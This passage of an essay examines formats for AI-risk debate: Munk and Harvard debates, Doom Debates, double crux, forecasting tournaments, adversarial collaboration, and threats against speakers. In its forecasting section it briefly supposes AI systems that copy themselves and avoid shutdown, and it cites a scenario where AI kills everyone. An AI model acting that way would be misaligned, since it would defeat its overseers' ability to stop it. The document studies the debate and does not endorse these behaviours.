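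An editor could have dealt with this in 2022 by asking each man to name the one argument he most wanted the other to answer, and delaying publication until both had done so, but nobody was in a position to ask. Pinker published his 2026 letters in *Quillette* and Alexander published his on his own blog, so many readers probably saw only one side. It would be easy to improve on this by putting both sides' letters on one page.

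### Two live events and their numbers

The best-known live debate on AI risk took place in Toronto in June 2023, in the same series that had put Pinker off. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for it, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke against. Audience support for the motion fell from 67 per cent before the debate to 64 per cent afterwards, with the rest opposed.

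Both sides could claim victory. The sceptics gained ground, which counts as winning under the rules of the series, but nearly two-thirds of voters still thought AI threatened human existence. The totals also don't show how many people changed their minds. Three voters in every hundred may have switched to the sceptics, or 23 may have switched to them and 20 away. The motion was unclear in the way Pinker complains about. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent could vote for it because that risk is alarming, or against it because extinction is very unlikely.

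An event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 produced better data, since the organisers matched each person's answers from before and after. The moderator, Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, and the speaker, Soares, reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case he and Yudkowsky make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then took questions from Kestin for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Kestin acted as a moderator rather than an opponent, and put objections he had collected beforehand from colleagues and AI safety researchers, such as the suggestion that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

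About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 per cent to 70, but the average rose by only 6 points. The median exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the reported figures are the midpoints of the 40–60 and 60–80 ranges, so the median could jump 20 points if a few people in the middle moved up one range. Of the 89 respondents, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

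Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the objections, but they admit that the evidence is weak. If the two experts who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, there would have been a one in four chance that both lowered them. The experts also rated their own knowledge, so "expert" here may mean anything from a safety researcher to a keen reader.

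The Harvard figures support Pinker's point about audiences. Kestin and Soares based their question on one in the AI Impacts survey, and the researchers who answered that one gave a median of 5 per cent. The Harvard audience started at 50 per cent. Some of that gap comes from the added words about unimpeded development and from the two years between the surveys, but people who choose to attend a talk about AI killing everyone aren't a random sample. Another 40 people filled in only the first Harvard survey. If many of them left because they were unconvinced, the event moved its audience less than the figures suggest.

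Someone who wants to keep experts in the debate can learn very little from either set of votes, because a speaker may win over half the audience and still decide never to debate again. It is more useful to record who declined the invitation and why, whether the speakers would accept the same terms again, and whether they did when asked. These records should be separate for each side. If eight of ten worried researchers would come back but only one of ten sceptics would, the average of 45 per cent hides that the organiser is about to run out of sceptics.

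### Podcast debate and the ideological Turing test

Podcasts remove the vote and give speakers more time. Liron Shapira's *Doom Debates* is the most persistent attempt to use the format for debates about AI risk. Shapira is a member of PauseAI and argues one side himself, so his guests face an opponent who also runs the programme, chooses the title and writes the description.

Live debate works well for some guests. After the attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026, the AI engineer John Alioto went on Shapira's show to argue that Yudkowsky's talk of destroying rogue data centres was violent rhetoric that had helped cause the attack. Although the subject was heated, Shapira thanked him in *Was Yudkowsky's "Destroy A Rogue Data Center" Comment a Call For Violence?* for an extremely respectful debate in good faith. The running order includes a segment on how Alioto would rewrite Yudkowsky's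 article, a good question for any critic because it asks for a version the critic could accept.

Others refuse to debate at all. In October 2026 Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who found the kill switch for the WannaCry computer worm, mocked an episode in which another security expert, Zack Korman, had debated Shapira. According to Shapira in *Top Cybersecurity Expert Calls AI Doomers “F**king Stupid”*, Hutchins attributed to him a line he had never said. Shapira corrected it, gave his reasons and invited Hutchins on the show. Hutchins replied that he would "sooner watch paint dry" and blocked him. He later wrote that he had better things to do than debate how to stop an "imaginary god machine".

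This account comes from the host, who was part of the quarrel, but Hutchins's reasons are familiar. He rejects the question, as Dietterich did with the AI Impacts survey, and he has little to gain, since he already has more than 100,000 YouTube subscribers and has made his own video about what he calls cybersecurity's "doomer problem". Politeness might not have changed his answer, but the episode Shapira made about the refusal could affect other people's. In it, Shapira called Hutchins a clown and rebutted him point by point. A security researcher who sees that episode learns that publicly turning Shapira down may be as unpleasant as accepting, and may decide to ignore him altogether.

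In June 2026 Shapira tried a more theatrical format at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, Shapira defended three claims for 15 minutes each against a queue of challengers, and a challenger had to leave once half the audience had raised their flags. The nine challengers averaged about five minutes each. They didn't need to prepare or commit an evening, and Shapira says it was fun, but the format doesn't suit arguments that take longer than a few minutes to explain. The first challenger said he would "steelman" the opposing case, meaning put it as strongly as possible, so in at least one exchange Shapira may have been debating a view that nobody present held.

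The ideological Turing test is the most useful thing an organiser could borrow from *Doom Debates*. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in 2011 and named it after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. In his version, someone answers questions as though they held their opponents' views, and judges who do hold those views try to tell them apart from real believers. Debaters usually use a simpler version, in which each restates the other's position until the other accepts the summary as correct.

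The simpler version catches misunderstandings before they take up much of the debate, and it is hard to fake because the opponent decides who has passed. In the running order for Shapira's argument with the short seller Steven Balik, the host passes the test half an hour in, and a segment on common ground begins about 15 minutes later. The next segment is about Balik's name for Yudkowsky, "esotererrorist", so any agreement they reached didn't settle the question of tone. The label "passes" is Shapira's own, so an organiser should get the opponent to confirm the result on the record.

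The test doesn't work when the person whose view is being restated is absent. In the Alioto debate, Shapira restated Yudkowsky's position on airstrikes, and Alioto told him he had it wrong. Yudkowsky could have settled that in a sentence, but without him the two men were arguing about how to read an article. Passing the test also doesn't make anyone right, since a person can describe even astrology well enough to satisfy an astrologer.

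### Conversations edited for readers

In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began publishing a long series of conversations between Yudkowsky and researchers who disagreed with him. Most were typed in private chat channels, and the institute published them as lightly edited logs. In the first, Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, argued with Yudkowsky about how hard alignment would be, while Nate Soares moderated. Ngo and Soares kept running summaries in a shared document, which the institute also published.

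The format addresses several complaints that researchers had made to Wei Dai two years earlier. Rohin Shah had valued the speed of private chat but worried that outsiders couldn't follow it. Here, readers got both the chat and a summary. Shah's own conversation with Yudkowsky began with his summary of the Ngo debate and people's comments on it, which is close to a written ideological Turing test.

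At least one of the disagreements produced forecasts that anyone could check. Paul Christiano, who expected AI to advance more smoothly than Yudkowsky did, gave AI an 8 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by about two to one, the ratio of the two estimates, and it is weak evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

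Participants in the series gave up many hours and let their half-formed remarks become permanent, and the logs are so long that probably few outsiders have read them all. The people who accepted already knew each other's work and mostly took the danger seriously. The format works well for a dispute within a field, but it is unclear whether a sceptic like Hutchins would sit through it.

An interview in which the host puts the other side's case is much easier for the guest. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk told Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, that he would put to him some arguments that people worried about AI safety were likely to make. He then took Kaplan through the Hugging Face incident and asked why it wasn't as alarming as it looked. Kaplan had already compared the chance of extinction by AI to the chance of aliens landing tomorrow. Mounk condensed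 the transcript for publication and pointed readers to an article making the opposite case that week, so they could find the opposing view even though Kaplan never had to face an opponent. But an interviewer usually knows the arguments less well than someone who has spent years on them, and may accept an answer whose flaws a specialist would have exposed.

Pinker accepts conversations like this. Two months after he refused Alexander, he talked about AI doom on Michael Shermer's podcast, in an episode called *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). He had also let the writer Richard Hanania publish an email discussion between them, and Hanania said in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* that talking to Pinker and another sceptic had shifted his views quite a bit. But Hanania was already writing against the doomers' case, and the title of Shermer's episode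 suggests that he was a sympathetic host. A sceptic who talks only to people who half agree with him may concede or learn very little. The hard part for an organiser is to keep these conversations comfortable while including a real opponent.

### Terms to offer a reluctant expert

An organiser can offer terms that address the objections above. Nobody has tested whether such terms bring experts back, and they are based mainly on what a few people said when they refused or agreed to take part.

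Sending written questions in advance helps people who think slowly or fear an ambush. It also gives Alexander most of what he wanted. If he means to read out ten of Pinker's sentences, he can send them with links a week ahead, so that Pinker can check the context and decide which he still believes. An answer given after a week's thought is better evidence of someone's views than an immediate one. The moderator must still be free to ask follow-up questions, or the guest will just read out prepared answers.

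A right to correct the transcript protects speakers from having a hasty remark stay on the page for years. They should be able to fix wrong figures and garbled sentences freely, but if they want to change a claim, the original should stay, with a dated note beside it. Otherwise the opponent's reply may answer something that no longer appears. If there is a video, correcting the transcript won't stop a bad ten-second clip from circulating on X, so the organiser should agree with the speakers before recording who may publish clips. Some experts will prefer no video at all.

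Both speakers should agree on the moderator, who shouldn't be one of the debaters. At Harvard, Kestin later wrote up the results with the speaker he had questioned, and on *Doom Debates* the host is usually the opponent. A sceptic may reasonably turn down both arrangements, though neither is dishonest. If the speakers can't agree on a moderator, each could choose someone to question the other. The moderator could spend the first ten minutes on the ideological Turing test and move on even if one speaker fails, since some people will never accept any summary of their views.

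An organiser who drops the vote loses some publicity but almost no information, since the Toronto figures were so uninformative. Instead, each speaker could write a paragraph a week later on what they would now put differently. Many will write that they would change nothing. That answer is still worth publishing, because readers will have just read the conversation and can judge whether the answer is reasonable.

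If the expert still says no, the organiser should keep the refusal private and ask for something smaller, such as a contribution to a jointly written text or one objection for a moderator to put to the other side. Kestin's colleagues supplied their objections this way. An expert can write a good objection in ten minutes, without facing audience comments about their appearance.

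## Having opponents work on a joint forecast or text

An expert who won't debate an opponent may still agree to work with one. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree in advance on a question and a method, and publish together. They have no audience to win over while they work, and neither side can finish without the other. Social scientists have used the format since at least the 1990s, usually to find out why two teams got conflicting results. Organisers have since tried it on AI risk, so part of the evidence comes from that debate.

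### From choosing the pair to publishing

The first step is to choose the opponents. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 of these projects. The scholars often advised picking someone who respects the other side's ideas and is willing to learn from them. The opponents don't need to be friends, since some of the scholars knew nothing of each other's work at the start. If the best-known defender of a view refuses, Isch and colleagues suggest inviting a less central collaborator who shares it. An organiser who can't get a famous sceptic could try one of the sceptic's co-authors.

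The opponents then agree on a question. This takes longer than it sounds, because they often use the same word for different things. Before they can use a question like "Will AI be a catastrophe?", they have to agree on how many people would have to die, by what date, and how to tell whether AI was the cause.

Each side next writes down which findings would change its mind, before anyone has seen them. Several scholars recommended a written agreement at this stage, which one described "almost as a contract". The agreement should commit both sides to publishing whatever the outcome.

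A neutral person, usually called an arbiter or moderator, helps settle disputes about the method and chases people who are late. Arbiters told Isch and colleagues that they sometimes paused heated meetings or moved the two sides into separate email threads. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which participants had received which treatment, so that she couldn't favour either side.

Finally, the opponents publish their findings and a list of what they still dispute. The list lets them sign the text without pretending to agree. One of the projects that Isch and colleagues traced broke down at this stage, and the two sides published separate papers.

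### Finding a double crux

A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change a person's mind on the main question. A double crux is a claim that is a crux for both opponents, who disagree about whether it is true. *Double Crux*, a LessWrong explanation of the idea, gives the example of two people arguing about spending on space exploration. Arguing for or against space does not settle the disagreement, so they ask what they would have to know about the universe to answer the question.

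In an invented exchange about AI risk, Ana wants AI companies to stop training more powerful systems, and Ben thinks they should carry on. Ana asks what would make him support a halt. "If a system could copy itself to other computers and keep people from switching it off," he says, "but I don't expect that this decade." Ana does expect it, so Ben asks what she would do if it never happened. "If good testers looked for it every year until 2030 and found nothing," she says, "I'd stop asking for a halt."

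Their double crux is whether competent testers will find this ability in an AI system before 2030. Ben then asks whether it would count if the system showed the ability only after the testers removed its safeguards. Ana thinks it would and Ben thinks it wouldn't, so they have to agree on more precise wording before either can make a useful forecast. They may also disagree about whether AI will destroy many jobs by 2030, but they can leave that out if it wouldn't change either person's view of a halt.

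The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, published the method more as informal advice than as a fixed procedure. One reader of the original post suspected that the crux contributed little, and that the method worked mainly by giving people something to do other than try to win. If so, an organiser could get much of the benefit from any shared task. The 2021 conversations between Yudkowsky and his critics don't show whether the method would have helped, because nobody applied it systematically.

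The method also assumes that both people accept the same kind of evidence. Ben wants a demonstration. If Ana's real reason for worry is a long theoretical argument, years of reassuring tests may not change her view much, whatever she says beforehand.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the first large attempt to have opponents forecast AI risk together. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons or climate. The others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead.

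Participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them online within their own group, either experts or superforecasters. The two groups exchanged arguments only later. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

Rewarding good forecasts was difficult because nobody could wait until 2100 to pay the winners, and extinction would leave nobody to pay. Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed also scoring people on how well they predicted other forecasters' judgements. If you think extinction is 10 per cent likely but expect the others to say 1 per cent, you can report both numbers and be rewarded if you are right about the others. The tournament offered bonuses to people who did this well and also wrote persuasive explanations, according to the Forecasting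 Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

The bonuses didn't produce agreement. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months. Even among the most active participants, few people changed their minds.

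The bonuses also didn't keep everyone in. A reader commenting on the announcement gave the drop-out rates as 19 per cent for superforecasters and 51 per cent for experts. If those figures are right, about half of the experts left a project they had volunteered for. The experts came from several fields, so the rate for AI experts alone may have been different. The reader thought joining was a stranger choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, who already spent evenings on forecasts.

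Participants described problems more mundane than hostility. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, often waited more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten the reasoning. This participant was on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and would have found a team of three to five more engaging. Another wanted video calls and a chat server because they had never changed their own mind or anyone else's in a slow comment thread. A third said that by the time experts and superforecasters met, people were tired and the rules no longer required them to post. An organiser can fix most of this fairly easily by introducing the opponents in the first week, in small groups that can talk.

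The format in which organisers ask for a forecast can also affect the answer. In a separate survey, members of the public put the probability of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in …") instead of a percentage. An institute employee said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among experts and superforecasters. Two opponents should still state their estimates in both forms, in case part of their disagreement comes from the format.

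### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

Some critics of the tournament thought the sceptics had never really taken in the case for worrying about AI. Scott Alexander suggested that a couple of months of discussion, among a dozen other questions, wasn't enough even for a smart person. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

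The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, from tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1 per cent. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers or generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, recommended many of them. The recruiters looked for good communicators who could collaborate.

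For eight weeks the participants argued on a private online platform. Every two weeks each participant also had a call with someone from the other side, in which each summarised the other's view and they looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls and stepped in a few times when an online exchange became combative. The sceptics also read background material and questioned outside experts on AI risk.

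The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end | Median hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 80 |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 31 |

The estimates converged only slightly, and little of that was due to the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

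In a final survey, each side could list the other's best arguments about as the other side would have put them. One sceptic, writing in the voice of the concerned, included a complaint about the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". Seven of the 11 sceptics said they were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied, compared with six satisfied and three dissatisfied among the 11 concerned participants. Some people still thought the others had misunderstood them.

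The project also showed more precisely where the two groups disagreed. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They differed about what would follow and how soon. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic gave 2450. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. This question covered a broader list of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and very low well-being. A public debate between "doomers" and "sceptics" would probably have hidden how much of the dispute was about timing.

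### The cruxes they found

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each crux, they estimated how likely an event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened. From these two figures and the participant's overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe, the researchers could work out the chance of catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

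Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent might lower it to 6.2 per cent if an event that is 20 per cent likely happens, and raise it to 29.7 per cent if it doesn't. The average of the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is the original 25 per cent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). A good crux is an event that is reasonably likely and would change the estimate a lot.

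This rule limits how much a firm sceptic can expect to change. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1 per cent saw a one-in-five chance of later moving to 1 per cent. That chance alone would put their present estimate at 0.2 per cent or more, contradicting the 0.1. The project could therefore never have found a crux that a typical sceptic expected to be persuasive. Organisers who want a crux to move both sides should include some people with less extreme estimates.

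One of the strongest cruxes due to resolve by 2030 resembles Ana and Ben's. It was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant thought this 25 per cent likely and the median sceptic 1 per cent. If a group did find this, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1 per cent. The median concerned estimate would be 25 per cent with such a finding and about 23 per cent without it. Knowing the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, so real participants were much harder to move than Ana and Ben.

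Several popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. The median person in each group wouldn't have changed their estimate at all in response to faster economic growth in the 2020s or a law requiring tests of AI models before release. An organiser could spend a whole evening on either subject without bringing either side closer to changing its mind about extinction.

The views of respected colleagues mattered much more. The median concerned participant's estimate would be 6 per cent if leading alignment researchers changed their minds by 2030, and 32 per cent if they didn't. For sceptics, the best crux was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only in response to surprising new information, but deference could also explain it. Either way, an organiser who brings one sceptic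 to a workshop full of worried researchers leaves out the people that sceptic would be most likely to follow.

The two sides also weighed evidence differently. The concerned gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly and wanted real demonstrations. Discussing one more forecast won't remove that difference, but it can help both sides see what to watch for.

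### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Participants had badly underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of its gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. Across the Olympiad and three tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

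Over all 38 questions, the experts and the other group were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change. The institute found no meaningful link between someone's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimate of long-term risk, so the early results tell us little about who is right about extinction.

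The results also wouldn't have settled the argument between the 2023 groups. The median sceptic in that project gave the same 0.12 per cent chance of catastrophe whether or not AI passed a coding test the project had specified. Someone who always expected capable AI but doubts that it will cause a catastrophe has no reason to become more worried when it proves capable. The more informative cruxes, including the one about METR, may not be resolved until 2030.

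### A joint text by two rival camps

In April 2025 two groups published influential and opposed accounts of the future of AI. *AI 2027* is a fictional scenario in which AI begins to automate its own research and soon surpasses humans. In one ending, the AI kills everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts gradual change instead. Members of the two camps held a debate that year, but according to *On different worldviews*, a commentary on the dispute, they didn't have enough time to properly discuss the questions their disagreement depended on. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, said a middle ground was hard to find partly because people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding another.

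The camps then wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the magazine *Asterisk* published on 12 November 2025. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind *AI 2027*.

They agreed on more than their readers might have guessed. According to an abstract of the text, they agreed that AI could still be failing at routine tasks in 2029 and yet have an economic impact comparable to the internet's. They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, so training a model to behave well isn't enough to make it safe. They wanted to keep AI from controlling critical systems by itself, and they favoured transparency from developers, independent audits and governments that can follow what companies are doing. They opposed letting AI systems improve themselves without monitoring and supported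 spreading useful AI through the economy.

The writers state their main disagreement near the top of the text and leave it unresolved. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade, possibly with superintelligence and factories that build things atom by atom. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to bring year-by-year improvement, as earlier technologies did. Stating this early let them all endorse the same policies without seeming to have changed sides. A legislator can act on their shared call for audits without deciding which forecast is right.

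Kokotajlo recommended the article to his own readers as common ground. It is unclear whether the five have kept working together. Kapoor and Narayanan were still arguing publicly about AI risk in autumn 2026, but they had been prolific before the joint text and would probably have continued without it.

### Whether finishing together counts as success

The obvious objection to the format is that participants end up believing what they believed before. Adversarial collaborations in other fields have a similar record. About a third of the scholars in Isch and colleagues' survey said somebody had changed their beliefs, a quarter said nobody had, and most of the rest said it was complicated. None thought the results had favoured their opponent more, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough.

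If the aim is to keep experts in a debate, a discussion should be judged by whether opponents can state each other's case and would work together again, even if neither changed their mind. By that standard, the scholars' answers are encouraging. Twenty-seven of the 29 said they would do another adversarial collaboration, though nine of those had reservations. Most reported no conflict or only minor conflict, and one had found the usual exchange of article, comment and reply much more confrontational.

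Few unhappy people answered the survey, however. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody who had begun a project and abandoned it replied. They acknowledge this, and add that some scholars seem to lack the temperament for such work. The institute chose participants for its 2023 project partly because they were collaborative, so their good manners don't show that the format makes people more civil.

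The institute says it needed capable, committed participants to test whether the tournament had failed because people hadn't engaged properly. That was a sensible choice for its purpose, but it leaves organisers with little evidence about the people they most want to keep, since only two of the 11 sceptics were experts in any of the tournament's fields. A machine learning researcher who thinks the question is silly would have been hard to recruit, and perhaps harder to keep for eight weeks.

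The work is also slow. If everyone in the 2023 project had worked the median hours for their group, the total would have been about 1,200 hours, not counting the moderators' time. Isch and colleagues reply that the effort comes early and can save time later, because opponents settle their objections before publication rather than afterwards. This argument is stronger for an experiment that takes a few months than for a forecast about 2100. For most organisers, a joint text like the one in *Asterisk* is more realistic.

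Nobody has tracked whether the participants took a larger part in public debate afterwards. The 2023 project took place in private and the report on it uses pseudonyms, so someone could complete and enjoy it but still stay out of public debate.

### Pay, prizes and authorship

Payment may have kept people in the 2023 project. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks, or 24 to 80 hours in total, and paid them by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, the paid maximum, and the median concerned participant worked 31, not far above the minimum. The lowest reported total was 25 hours, so it seems that nobody quit early.

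Participants who were offered the same payment therefore did very different amounts of work. The sceptics had extra reading to do, but the money may also have mattered less to safety researchers who had other paid work. Some participants worked extra unpaid hours, which suggests that money wasn't their only motive. Payment also had only a limited effect in the Reddit experiment described earlier.

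The evidence for prizes is weaker. One participant gave three reasons for staying in the 2022 tournament even when it felt like a drag: having promised to, wanting to see more forecasting in the world, and money, both for performing well and for continuing. This is one person's account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the prize from that of the payment for staying. If the reported drop-out rate is right, about half of the experts left despite the same rewards.

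Authorship works differently, because contributors get it only if they finish. Some scholars told Isch and colleagues that they had joined because a collaboration seemed more likely to get published and noticed. Others said determined junior co-authors had kept the project moving. Junior researchers need publications more and usually have less invested in either theory, so an organiser might pair each senior opponent with a junior colleague. But authorship would be a poor incentive for anyone who wants to keep their views private.

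| Incentive | Where organisers used it | Evidence that it kept people |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | The 2023 project | The sceptics' median hours matched the paid maximum, but there was no unpaid group for comparison |
| Prizes for persuasion and for predicting others' forecasts | The 2022 tournament | One participant named money among three reasons for staying; about half of the experts reportedly left |
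| Authorship | Scientific collaborations and the 2025 joint text | Some scholars in the survey by Isch and colleagues joined for the publication, but nobody from an abandoned project answered |

To find out whether pay matters, an organiser could invite everyone back for a second round and offer the fee to a randomly chosen half. One project would be too small to give a clear answer. If 9 of 11 paid participants returned and 6 of 11 unpaid ones did, chance would produce a gap at least that wide more than one time in three. Several organisers would have to run the same trial and combine their results.

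## Reducing the personal cost of speaking

Deleting insults from a forum or finding a moderator both speakers trust doesn't help a speaker who gets a threat at home, or whose employer objects to the recording a week later. Consequences like these can come from strangers, political opponents, allies or employers. Most of the evidence from 2026 is news reports and one-sided accounts, and very little of it shows that anyone stopped speaking.

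### Threats and violence

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, setting the gate on fire but injuring nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly threatening to burn the building down. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, investigators also found a document with the names and addresses of other AI executives. Some of them may be much less famous than Altman and have less protection.

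Two days later, police arrested two other people over a shooting that early reports described as a second attack on the house. OpenAI said the shooting had no connection to Altman, so it is poor evidence of hostility over AI.

Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages on a public chat server run by the campaign group PauseAI. Transformer reported that PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz wrote that none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that Moreno-Gama had no formal role in the group. He found that nearly all the prominent people who fear extinction had condemned the attack. Much of the cheering for the attack came from the general public on Instagram and Reddit.

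In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the investor Garry Tan called the suspect, Moreno-Gama, a PauseAI member and the attack the predictable endpoint of an ideology. But posting on an open server doesn't make someone a member in any useful sense. Mowshowitz points out that nobody knows whether the group's rhetoric influenced Moreno-Gama or whether he sought out the server because of views he already held. People who argue peacefully that AI could kill everyone now also have to answer for him. Mowshowitz complains that some critics attack them for not condemning violence loudly enough, or in exactly the right words.

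He also wants people on his own side to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", even if they believe it. An organiser could adopt this rule without weakening the argument much. A speaker could still say that training a certain system might kill millions of people, and others could dispute that claim.

People who are not executives have also faced threats. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, reported that one investor had called for violence against him and another had lied about him. His post, quoted by Mowshowitz, didn't name the investors or repeat their words, so readers can't judge how serious the threat was. Marcus also didn't say that he would speak less. Taipei Times (2026) reports that on 6 April someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre,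 and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson's case concerned a local building project, not extinction, but an academic who speaks about AI probably has security more like a councillor's than a billionaire's.

### Accusations of serving China

Robert Wright's *AI and the New McCarthyism*, published in NonZero in May 2026, describes a different kind of attack. Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted a livestream on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation. His guests were two American safety advocates and two Chinese experts, one from Tsinghua University and one from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Nathan Leamer, who runs the campaign group Build American AI, wrote that Sanders had let in two members of organisations controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. He also shared a post accusing a US senator of endorsing "America's surrender to China".

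Build American AI has the backing of the anti-regulation group Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Shapira, the Americans Wright was defending were Sanders, Max Tegmark and David Krueger. Tegmark and Krueger are researchers who had warned about AI for years.

A critic can reasonably ask who employs a speaker, and how freely someone at a Chinese institution can contradict the government in Beijing. But the posts Wright quotes don't address the guests' arguments, and "surrender" is an accusation of bad motive. A moderator could require anyone who alleges foreign influence to name the connection and explain which claim it makes less credible. The same rule should apply to allegations about money from AI companies or effective altruist funders.

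Wright worries most about people of Chinese ancestry in the American technology industry, who may find it especially risky to support cooperation with China. This seems plausible, but he gives no example of anyone who kept quiet. Wright also limits the comparison in his title. He notes that Leamer hasn't tried to get anyone fired, and says he doesn't expect anything like the Hollywood blacklists himself. Tegmark, at least, was still welcome on both left and right, since he appeared on the podcast of Steve Bannon, a right-wing nationalist, on the same day as the livestream.

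### Calling out people who join AI companies

Allies can also make speaking out harder. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, thinks activists should publicly name safety-minded people who take jobs at the leading AI companies. In Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore says she called Joe Carlsmith a sellout after he joined Anthropic, and argues that nobody can be serious about safety and work there.

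Elmore wants elected governments to stop companies from developing more powerful AI until people know how to develop it safely. She distrusts anyone who is reluctant to stop first and work out the rest later. She also suspects that people who own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI partly hope their company wins. She thinks the dispute over whether a few companies should bring about superintelligence at all is too large for the two sides to count as allies.

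Elmore's case is strongest when she criticises a decision. A respected safety researcher may make a company look more careful than it is, so it is reasonable to ask in public why they took the job. Carlsmith can answer that question, but it is harder to see how Amanda Askell of Anthropic could answer Elmore's description of her as "one of the most egocentric and hubristic people ever".

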